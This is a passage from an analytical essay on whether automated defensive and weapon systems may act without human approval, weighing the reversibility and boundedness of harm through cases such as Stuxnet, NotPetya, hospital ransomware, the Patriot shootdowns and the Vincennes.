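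Smeets sees reversibility as a source of leverage for the attacker. He imagines malware that copies a victim's data before wiping the disks, so that the attacker can offer to return the data once the conflict ends. This would work somewhat like economic sanctions, except that the attack could stay secret and the victim's leader could back down without public embarrassment. Smeets and Herbert Lin also argue in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2018) that control over whether an attack is reversed may encourage the victim to comply.

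But Smeets also argues that an attack usually has to cause effects outside computers, such as damage to a power plant, to put much pressure on a government, and that those effects are hard to reverse. Effects that stay inside computers are easier to reverse but may be too mild to matter, so the attacks that best meet the condition may be the least useful.

Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, doubts that reversible attacks would calm a crisis between nuclear powers. He cites war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which American officials and experts thought cyberattacks would escalate a crisis. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after using conventional weapons. Restoring the data after an attack does not undo any retaliation it provoked.

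Some philosophers and lawyers go beyond recommending reversible attacks and argue that a military sometimes has a duty to use them. In *Moral Cyber Weapons*, Denning and Strawser (2014) start from the principle that nobody should order others to cause or face unnecessary harm in pursuit of a good goal. They conclude that if an attack is already justified, and a remote cyberattack would work about as well as sending people with bombs, the military must choose the cyberattack. They expect that a power grid could be running again within hours or days after a cyberattack, whereas rebuilding it after bombing could take years.

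The duty they describe does not apply when a cyberattack cannot be aimed or predicted as well as the alternative. They find the Stuxnet worm a difficult case because it destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges without endangering anyone there, but also infected tens of thousands of other computers. They are open to the view that slightly inconveniencing many people is better than killing a few with a bomb.

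The law professor Duncan Hollis proposed a similar legal duty in *A Duty to Hack and the Boundaries of Analogical Reasoning* (Opinio Juris, 2015). He acknowledged that the law of war does not generally require states to try hacking first. His proposal would also require them to minimise physical harm to military targets, whereas existing law mainly protects civilians.

Both duties concern the choice of weapon, and a commander can fulfil either one while personally approving every attack. Both also involve comparing a cyberattack with a bomb, which makes almost any outage look mild. In everyday network defence, the alternative to acting at once is usually to wait a few minutes for an analyst, and a needless outage looks much worse compared with that wait.

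## Which non-lethal effects cannot be undone or contained?

Cyberattacks and radio interference have wrecked machines, permanently erased data, exposed medical secrets and contributed to deaths. Most of these incidents were deliberate, so they show what non-lethal means can do, but not how often defensive software makes mistakes. They are still relevant to Premise 3 because defensive software uses many of the same commands as an attacker to delete files, replace programs and cut connections. A mistaken command can do as much damage as a malicious one.

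### Damaged equipment

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant spin until they broke. Wilson and Donnelly's *Cyber Operations and the Threshold for Cyber Warfare* describes how it sent recordings of normal readings to the control room while this happened. In 2010, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran could replace the broken centrifuges but could not repair them.

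The attackers behind Stuxnet intended to damage equipment at Natanz, but probably did not intend the malware to reach tens of thousands of other computers. The malware spread out of control, but the physical damage stayed bounded because Stuxnet ran its destructive code only where it found the particular arrangement of equipment used at Natanz. The only well-documented physical damage was there. *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities* (Carvelli, 2018), by a US Army officer, says that Stuxnet irreversibly damaged industrial systems around the world, which seems to be wrong.

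On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers sent commands to a large number of the satellite company Viasat's home modems at once and overwrote key data in their memory, which took tens of thousands of them offline. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the modems as "not permanently unusable" because a factory reset would fully restore them, although people often call them destroyed. The company still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, since that was often the quickest way to reconnect a customer.

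The attack was therefore technically reversible but poorly contained. It hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. Western governments concluded that Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. If so, most of the victims were bystanders. Replacing a modem also could not undo the effects of messages that Ukrainians had been unable to send on the first day of the war.

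Attackers struck Poland's energy system during snowstorms on 29 December 2025. They reached at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. On many controllers they installed corrupted firmware, the built-in software a device needs to start. They had put 240 invalid bytes where the program begins, so each controller kept crashing and restarting. On other controllers they deleted every file. Researchers at the security company Dragos, quoted by The Record, found that the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair at the site".

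The attackers intended this destruction, and the damage to some of the controllers could not be reversed. But the wider harm was small. The farms kept generating electricity, although the grid's operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska calculated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The size of the farms and the spare capacity elsewhere limited the harm, rather than any restraint by the attackers.

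A second attack that day got further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that attackers had shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Its operators responded quickly enough to keep the outage short and the heating on. At a much larger heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software detected and blocked data-destroying malware. Premise 2 is meant to allow this kind of automatic action.

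### Erased data

NotPetya did damage far beyond its target, Ukraine. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid this malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself from computer to computer. It displayed a ransom demand, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that victims could not recover their files by paying. The attackers clearly intended to erase the files, but it is less clear whether they intended the malware to reach the rest of the world or just did not care.

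The harm was neither reversible nor bounded. According to TechTarget, the malware reached Heritage Valley, an American health system, probably through a medical software supplier. Heritage Valley lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology computers for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns*. The drug company Merck stopped production and had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile.

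Nobody could have predicted the cost, and it was hard to estimate even afterwards. An early count of losses that companies had reported came to $1.2 billion, while later estimates put the total at about $10 billion. Some of the losses fell on companies whose own computers were not infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that disruption spread from the infected companies to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits four-fold. Customers with few alternative suppliers were affected more.

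Reversibility can depend heavily on luck, as it did when the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, but NotPetya had wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled logins across its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that one copy survived on a server in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware arrived. Without the power cut, recovery would have taken much longer.

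Protective software can also spread out of control. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster exploited. Welchia generated so much traffic that it clogged networks at Air Canada and the US Navy. Its author apparently meant to help, so Welchia is closer to a defensive mistake than NotPetya. The harm was temporary, but nothing in the worm's design kept the harm within a known limit.

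### Exposed secrets

A data leak cannot be undone, even if the database can be restored from a backup. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London, and published stolen patient data 17 days later. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) records that Synnovis had fully restored its services by December 2024. Investigators needed more than a year to work out which hospitals and clinics the stolen data came from. Synnovis also obtained an injunction against using or publishing the data, but criminals are less likely than others to obey it.

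Whether the effects of leaking stolen data can be undone depends on what was stolen. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but a patient has no way to replace a leaked diagnosis. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hacker stole therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. Such harm also has no obvious bound, because anyone who obtains a copy of the data can make more.

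Defensive software can also disclose secrets. In 2014 Kaspersky's antivirus program found American government hacking tools on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. It uploaded them to the company in Russia, as it routinely did with suspicious files. Kaspersky later said that it had deleted the files, while American officials suspected that Russian intelligence had obtained secrets through the software. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A rule based only on changes to the computer would have wrongly classed the upload as harmless.

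### Patients in hospitals that lose their computers

The best evidence of physical harm comes from ransomware, malware that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using insurance records from Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. They compared the death rate of patients already in hospital when an attack began with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks, and checked whether the gap was larger than at hospitals without an attack.

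The death rate among patients at attacked hospitals was 0.77 percentage points higher, on a base of about 3.7%. That is a 21% relative increase, or roughly one extra death for every 130 patients, though the statistical evidence for it was borderline. When McGlave and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. The abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives a range of 34% to 38%. Straw and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research team of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period.

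The working paper, however, found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra deaths may therefore have been of people who would have died soon anyway, or the later effect may have been too small to detect. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that English hospitals infected in 2017 admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no difference in deaths.

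The number of patients at the American hospitals returned to normal within two to three weeks, so the attacks on those hospitals were reversible if the test is whether function returns. Some of them fail the stricter test, which requires repair before the interruption causes serious harm. The attackers wanted money, so any deaths were a later consequence that they risked but did not need.

An official investigation has linked one death directly to a cyberattack. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had "died unexpectedly" during the Synnovis attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* also lists 1,710 postponed operations and 170 recorded cases of patient harm, two of them severe. A Reuters report by Satter and Vicens called the hospital's statement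 one of the first confirmations of a death tied to hacking. Such confirmations are rare partly because doctors can seldom prove that a very ill patient would have lived if the computers had worked.

An attack on one hospital can harm patients at others, because ambulances take patients there instead. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of patients who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The study covered only a few dozen patients, so the exact figures are unreliable. McGlave and colleagues looked across the country and found no increase in deaths at hospitals near attacked ones.

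Hospitals sometimes cause the interruption themselves. *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that the hospital's pharmacy warned of prescription delays after the hospital disconnected its systems. People made that decision, and it may well have been right, but defensive software takes the same action when it isolates a network. Security measures can also slow staff down long after an incident. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. In the years after a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart tracing, and up to 36 more of every 10,000 heart attack patients died. The researchers suspected that new security procedures, such as extra logins, were responsible, though other differences between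 the hospitals might explain part of the result.

### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 300 metres. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*).

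Jamming a receiver, like jamming a radar, rarely has a lasting effect. The effects of spoofing can last longer, because other equipment on an aircraft may have stored the false time or position. Pilots have reported that terrain warnings, which alert them when they are about to hit the ground, stayed unreliable for the rest of a flight.

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost satellite navigation as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew tried to land in poor visibility, then gave up. Russian air defences then damaged the jet, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the jet.

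It is hard to know how much the interference contributed. A missile did the damage, and the jet might have been hit even with perfect navigation. But the interference made landing harder and may have kept the jet in a dangerous place for longer. If so, the deaths were partly an unintended consequence of interference that was probably meant for drones and that affected the receivers only temporarily.

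People who jam an attacking drone cannot choose where it comes down, and it may still carry explosives. Ukraine's air force regularly lists attacking drones as "locationally lost", usually because of electronic warfare, alongside those it has shot down. Operators can limit a jammer's power and direction in advance, but those settings do not limit what is in the air when the jammer is used.

### Retaliating against the wrong country

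A government's response to a cyberattack may do far more harm than the attack did. In a hypothetical case from Wilson and Donnelly, one country attacks another through computers in a third, and the victim retaliates against the third country, which had nothing to do with the attack.

People have blamed the wrong attacker before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. In 2018, Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware designed to look North Korean, and analysts needed time to recognize the deception.

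Even good investigators can disagree about who carried out an attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the December 2025 attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names a group that overlaps with Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. The investigators agree on the country, which may be enough for a diplomatic protest but is a poor basis for software that has to choose within a second which foreign servers to disable.

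There appears to be no public record of a government launching a serious attack on the wrong country in response to a cyberattack. Such mistaken retaliation is still theoretical. The "flash war" that Wilson and Donnelly discuss in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, in which an exchange between automated systems escalates too quickly for people to stop, is also theoretical. The paper also warns that defensive AI could overreact to harmless network events, but it doesn't describe a case where this led to a conflict.

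It is easy to see how such an exchange could grow. Suppose two countries each let software respond to an attack by disabling 20% more servers than they have just lost, and each response takes two seconds. Software on one side then disables ten of the other's servers by mistake. After 25 responses, the number disabled in a single response would be:

10 × 1.2^25 ≈ 950

That would take 50 seconds. If both sides capped each response at 50 servers, they would reach the cap at the ninth response, but the exchange would then continue at 50 servers every two seconds, so they would also need to limit the total number of servers.

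Real governments have mostly been slower and more restrained. After NotPetya, Western countries condemned Russia and imposed sanctions, and the US Department of Justice charged six Russian officers more than three years later. At least one government has responded with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, shortly after stopping an attempted cyberattack. But the two sides were already exchanging fire, so the strike is weak evidence of whether a cyberattack could start a war.

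The record is therefore mildly reassuring about escalation between states, but less so about automation, because people decided on these responses and usually had months to do so. If software struck back at once, leaders on the other side might have to decide how to respond before anyone had established that the strike was a mistake. Even if technicians could restore every server that afternoon, the other side might already have launched a missile that no one could recall.

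### Can rules exclude the dangerous actions?

A defender of Premise 3 can accept all of this and reply that nobody wants to automate everything. Rules could forbid software to destroy data, touch industrial equipment or act on foreign networks, and leave the rest automatic. The ban on acting on foreign networks would remove most of the risk of mistaken retaliation, because an error within one's own network, such as an office firewall blocking the wrong address, is unlikely to start a war.

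Carvelli proposes something similar for cyberattacks ordered by military commanders. When he wrote in 2018, a commander could approve the bombing of a building within minutes, but needed permission from the president or the defense secretary to put a virus on a router inside it. Getting that permission took hours or days. He would let commanders launch attacks from a list that senior officials had approved in advance, all with reversible effects. The list includes flooding a website with traffic and three of the reversible techniques that Rowe described.

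As an example, Carvelli suggests encrypting the computers at North Korea's two oil refineries, which would disrupt military transport and food production, and decrypting them later. This would pass his test because the attacker can restore the computers. But if farmers have no diesel at harvest time, crops will rot in the fields, and decrypting the computers won't recover the lost food. People who already have too little to eat could die. Nobody could state a reliable limit on that harm in advance, and a sudden shutdown might also damage the refineries.

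The same difficulty arises on an organisation's own network, because the harm from disconnecting a computer depends on what it was doing. A hospital would tell its software never to isolate a ventilator, but other equipment is easier to overlook. Straw and colleagues searched research papers and social media and collected 316 reports of harm to patients, many involving these less obvious systems. Staff reported that broken door controls had kept them from patients in an emergency, that networked blood fridges had failed, and that they had handed out whistles and bells because the call alarms did not work. The social media reports are hard to verify, but it is plausible that someone listing critical medical devices would omit door controls.

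A computer's importance can also change from hour to hour. A desktop in an empty office matters little until a nurse whose own computer has broken starts using it to check patients for drug allergies. The list of exempt devices would still describe it as an office desktop. An expiry time on blocks helps with many mistakes of this kind, but an hour-long block lasts too long for a patient having a stroke.

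Some systems have a safe way to stop. In 2017 attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware called Triton. An error in their code made the controllers shut the plant down, as engineers had designed them to do when something went wrong. The owner lost production, but the shutdown may have prevented an explosion. Automatic action is much easier to justify where engineers have worked out a safe state in advance. An intensive care unit has no such state, because its patients need continuous treatment.

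Narrow actions are also easier to defend than broad ones. At the large Polish heating plant, the security software blocked malware and left the plant running. If it had blocked a legitimate program by mistake, someone would have lost the use of that program, which is usually less serious than losing the whole computer. Operators can therefore do better with a short list of permitted actions than with a long list of prohibited ones. The drawback of a short list is that attackers will look for the machines the software may not touch, which are often the most important ones.

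The defender's reply works for narrow actions on machines whose uses the operator knows well. But being non-lethal is not enough to justify automatic action, because the term describes the intended means and does not guarantee that the results can be reversed or contained.

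## Is lethal engagement different in kind?

An action's lethality might still be enough to rule out taking it automatically. Under Premise 5, a machine may act without approval *only if* its mistakes are reversible and bounded. The most likely argument for this premise is that a mistaken killing differs from other mistakes in kind as well as in size.

### Nobody left to repay

Most ways of putting a mistake right require the victim to be alive. If a court wrongly imprisons a man for 20 years, nobody can give him back those years, but judges can clear his name, the state can pay him, and officials can admit to him that they were wrong. If a weapon kills someone by mistake, the person owed the correction or payment no longer exists. Neither of Goodin's two kinds of compensation is possible, because a dead person cannot pursue old ends or new ones.

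Governments sometimes pay the families of people they kill by mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over an Iranian airliner that one of its warships had shot down eight years earlier. The money could replace lost wages, but it did nothing for the passengers. Some countries with troops in Afghanistan made similar payments for civilian deaths while Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) welcomed the payments because they "reaffirm the value of life", which is a more modest claim than saying they make up for a death.

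A few non-lethal harms come close to death in this respect. A person left permanently unconscious by an injury cannot hear an apology either. But when a centrifuge is wrecked or a diagnosis is leaked, the person harmed is still alive and can demand redress.

American courts treat death as a special case for a similar reason. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. The plurality reasoned that death, "in its finality", differs more from life imprisonment than a 100-year sentence differs from one of a year or two. They concluded that the decision to impose death must be more reliable than for other punishments, and that someone must consider the defendant's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. They also objected that a mandatory death sentence treats people as "members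 of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Critics could make the same complaint about a weapon that fires at anyone who matches a programmed description.

However, the parallel does not support a ban. On the same day, the court held in *Gregg v. Georgia* that the death penalty for murder is not always unconstitutional. Because death is final, the justices demanded a more careful procedure for imposing it. War also differs from a trial in that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers because of the side they are on, without considering anyone's character or record. A human sniper often knows no more about a target's life than a machine would.

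### A person's mistake is just as final

The irreversibility of death is a reason to want fewer lethal mistakes, whether people or machines make them. It doesn't by itself show that a person must make the decision, because lethal mistakes by people can't be undone either.

A version of the earlier decision rule makes the point clearer. Suppose a missile defence system raises an alarm. Acting alone, the machine fires at the wrong target with probability *m*. If a person has to approve the shot, a mistaken shot still goes ahead with probability *h*. Each mistaken shot kills *L* people, and the delay while the person decides costs *d* lives per alarm on average, because some missiles get through. If lives are all that matters, the machine should act alone when:

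(m − h) × L < d

If the machine makes no more mistakes than the person and the delay causes any deaths, the machine should act alone however large *L* is. If the machine makes more mistakes, a large *L* is a strong reason not to let it act alone.

Suppose the machine fires wrongly in two alarms out of 1,000, and the person allows one mistaken shot in 1,000. Waiting for the person lets through one extra missile per 1,000 alarms, and each missile kills 20 people, so *d* is 0.02 lives per alarm. If the mistaken target is a fighter jet with a crew of two, letting the machine act alone costs an extra 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 lives per alarm, which is less than 0.02, so the machine should fire. If the mistaken target is an airliner with 290 people on board, the figure is 0.29, so the machine should ask the person first. The two mistakes are equally irreversible, and the answers differ because shooting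 down the airliner kills far more people.

The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen makes a legal version of this objection. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that the law requires a prescribed analysis before an attack but does not require that human judgment be part of it. He expects that machines may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. States disagree about whether he is right on the law, and he was writing about future weapons.

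People also misidentify targets and kill civilians. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but officers had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The aircraft had also been transmitting a civilian identification code. The investigators blamed stress, and suspected that some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

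The case shows that a person in the loop can make an enormous, irreversible mistake even with several minutes and accurate data. One case is not enough to establish that a machine would have done better. Aegis had the right altitude, but altitude alone is not enough to tell whether a pilot means harm.

More recent crews have made similar mistakes. In December 2024 another US cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It shot one down, and both aviators ejected and survived. If a fighter pilot shot down the three American F-15s lost over Kuwait in March 2026, as some accounts said, that would be another human mistake.

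People also catch mistakes that a machine would have made, sometimes within seconds. Scharre describes an American air attack in Serbia in April 1999 in which an officer was steering a bomb towards a suspected radar, using video from a camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field. A bomb guided only by coordinates would have hit the church. So *h* may be larger or smaller than *m*, depending on the weapon, the crew and the situation.

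### How Patriot went wrong

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how hard it can be to make lethal mistakes rare enough. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), engineers had based the classification criteria on missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been narrower.

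Several safeguards failed together. The Tornado's identification system was not sending a signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see little of what else was in the sky.

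The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way of knowing that, and a real missile would have hit them while they waited.

Nobody approved the second aircraft, the US Navy F-18, as a target. Patriot fired at a false missile track, and Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit a real aircraft. Scharre says the interceptor's seeker may have locked on to the F-18 after launch. Even a person who had carefully considered the shot would have been thinking about a ballistic missile.

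The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but 18% of its eleven engagements. Army investigators called the 18% rate unacceptable.

This gap between the two rates appears whenever real targets are rare. Suppose a system wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A defender who asks for a low error rate therefore has to say whether the rate is per aircraft or per shot.

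The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but fit the conditions in Iraq poorly, and it recommended more human control. But more control helps only if the operators can use it. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of training had concentrated on ballistic missiles. Some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly aircraft had "atrophied".

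### What a person might add besides accuracy

Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept that machines may become more accurate and still want a person to decide. They usually appeal to accountability, dignity, or a person's ability to stop a weapon that keeps making the same mistake. One can test whether each argument depends on irreversibility by imagining that medics could revive anyone a weapon killed by mistake, if they arrived within a day.

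Accountability would still matter. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, observes that "a machine cannot be court-martialed". Heyns considers who else could be held responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. A commander is normally responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but may not understand a weapon's software well enough for that test to apply. A manufacturer could pay damages, but the victim's family would probably have to sue in a foreign country that they cannot afford to reach. Heyns concludes that if nobody can be held responsible, the weapon is unethical and should be unlawful.

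People want someone to answer for a wrongly frozen bank account too, so accountability does not depend on irreversibility. A death makes accountability more urgent, because the victim cannot ask what happened, so somebody else must. This is a good argument for investigating every mistaken killing, but a weaker one for requiring a human to approve every shot. Heyns himself suggests that states could assign responsibility before they use a weapon, install recording equipment, and review the footage whenever the weapon kills. He also notes that a robot can leave a digital trail, which may make its actions easier to examine than a soldier's.

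Human approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held to account. American Forces Press Service reported that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Navy took no disciplinary action over Flight 655. Investigators could explain what had gone wrong in both cases, which has some value, but a good recording of a machine's actions might have let them do the same.

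The objection from dignity depends even less on irreversibility, because it holds that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone is wrong in itself, however accurate the algorithm is. Heyns says that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost, and that machines should not have this power because they "lack morality and mortality". He argues that if it is wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no number of lives saved can justify it. When he presented his findings to the Human Rights Council, UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quoted him as saying that taking any life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation".

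Someone who finds it degrading for a machine to select people for death would presumably still object if medics could reverse the death. Heyns does not rest his case on the finality of death, and his principle also covers "other grave consequences". His appeal to reversibility concerns policy. He wanted countries to pause work on these weapons to avoid steps that might be "difficult to reverse later".

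The dignity argument is strongest against a drone that hunts for enemy soldiers. It barely applies to a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since the gun targets people only by mistake. Soldiers also do much of their killing with little thought about the individual. An artillery crew that shells a trench has usually not thought about any particular soldier in it. Someone who makes the dignity argument but accepts artillery has to explain why a machine's choice is more degrading than a shell that lands on whoever is there. One possible answer is that the artillery crew at least know that they are killing people and have to live with it.

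A more practical advantage is that a human can stop a run of errors, which Scharre calls the human's role as a fail-safe. People approved or triggered both of Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003, but they also regained control quickly and stopped the system from firing at more friendly aircraft. The conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred, since the classification criteria and the poor identification equipment were the same for many other aircraft. By Scharre's account, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the day after the Tornado was lost, and the pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone. A fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more aircraft.

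This reply is mainly about bounded harm. Irreversibility makes each extra mistake worse because it is permanent, but people would want to stop a failing weapon even if medics could revive its victims. The reply also supports a weaker requirement than human approval before every shot. Most of the benefit would come from having a person who can stop the weapon after its first mistake, or from making the weapon wait for permission after each shot. Even then, people may be too slow. The *Gettysburg* fired at a second friendly aircraft before its crew understood what they had done to the first.

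### Lethal harm with a limit

Premise 4 is right that lethal harm cannot be reversed, but limits on ammunition, area, time and type of target can often bound it.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list payload, range and time in operation among the factors that make a weapon more dangerous. They suggest reducing the danger with electronic boundaries, time limits and a way to switch the weapon off remotely. They would even consider accepting a highly unpredictable weapon if its actual impact were negligible, which puts bounded harm ahead of the chance of a mistake.

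Phalanx, a gun that many navies fit to their ships, is a good example. Its radar finds an incoming missile in the last few kilometres of its flight, and in automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for human approval. Sauer points out that such defences are fixed in place, fire at objects rather than people, and operate only "within tightly set parameters and time frames". The crew decide when to switch on automatic mode.

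The ammunition also sets a limit. Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute, so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds. This limit holds whatever the crew do, but 21 seconds of fire could still destroy an aircraft or hit another ship.

In October 1989 the USS *El Paso* was testing its Phalanx gun against a target drone. The gun hit the drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. The gun had fired at the kind of object it was supposed to fire at, so a limit on target type did not prevent the death. The gun needed a limit on what could be behind the target.

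Some armoured vehicles carry a smaller system of the same kind. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect an incoming rocket, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle, and if so fires a burst of metal fragments at it from close range. No crew could approve the shot in time. The main danger is to soldiers on foot beside the vehicle, and an army can reduce it by keeping them further away. A false alarm might kill one or two people, which is irreversible and terrible for them, but it could not kill 290. The limit on possible harm is therefore fairly low, and the crew would be much more likely to die without the system.

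Short warning times do not always rule out human approval. The US Army's C-RAM, a land-based gun that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, automatically draws no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or shell and that no aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to let the gun fire. The gun aims itself, far better than a person could, so the person only has to make this quick check. Other countries run similar defences in modes that fire without it.

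Scharre thinks it matters that people are physically present at today's automatic defences. A ship's crew can cut the power to a gun that doesn't respond to their commands, even if a hacker has taken over its software. A supervisor in another country may be able to control a weapon only through its software, and may lose that control if the enemy jams the connection. The designers of a remote weapon therefore have to decide in advance what it will do when the connection fails. It could attack only targets that a person has already approved, attack those targets and also use limited force to defend itself, or look for new targets on its own. Only the first option limits lethal force to what a person has approved.

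### Until the magazine is empty

Scharre warns that, in the worst case, a failing autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Unlike the single-use Harpy, a drone that carries several missiles could hit several wrong targets, then return to base, reload and hit several more if nobody had noticed. Its ammunition limits only the harm it can do on each flight.

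The number of shots is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. The *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Flight 655 and killed 290 people, so even a limit of two missiles a day would have allowed those deaths. To limit deaths, a navy would have to control what the missiles could hit, for example by keeping airliners out of the area or forbidding automatic fire at anything as large and slow as an airliner.

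Identical weapons can fail together, just like identical copies of security software. The Defense Science Board counted up to 62 Patriot units in the 2003 war. If a shared flaw had made all of them fire at friendly aircraft on the same morning, the coalition could have lost 62 aircraft even if each crew had stopped its own battery after one shot. That harm would have been far beyond what commanders would accept, even though the crews had reacted as well as anyone could ask.

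Scharre's contrast with soldiers, who tend to make different mistakes from one another, is weaker when the soldiers have had the same training and watch the same equipment. Patriot crews throughout the force had learned to trust the system, so a misleading symbol on the screen might have fooled many of them.

Lethal harm can therefore be kept within a low bound, but this is easier for a short-range gun on a tank than for a network of long-range missiles. Premise 4 treats these weapons alike because mistakes with either can't be undone, even though the damage they could do differs by a factor of hundreds.

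### Airbags, brakes and driverless cars

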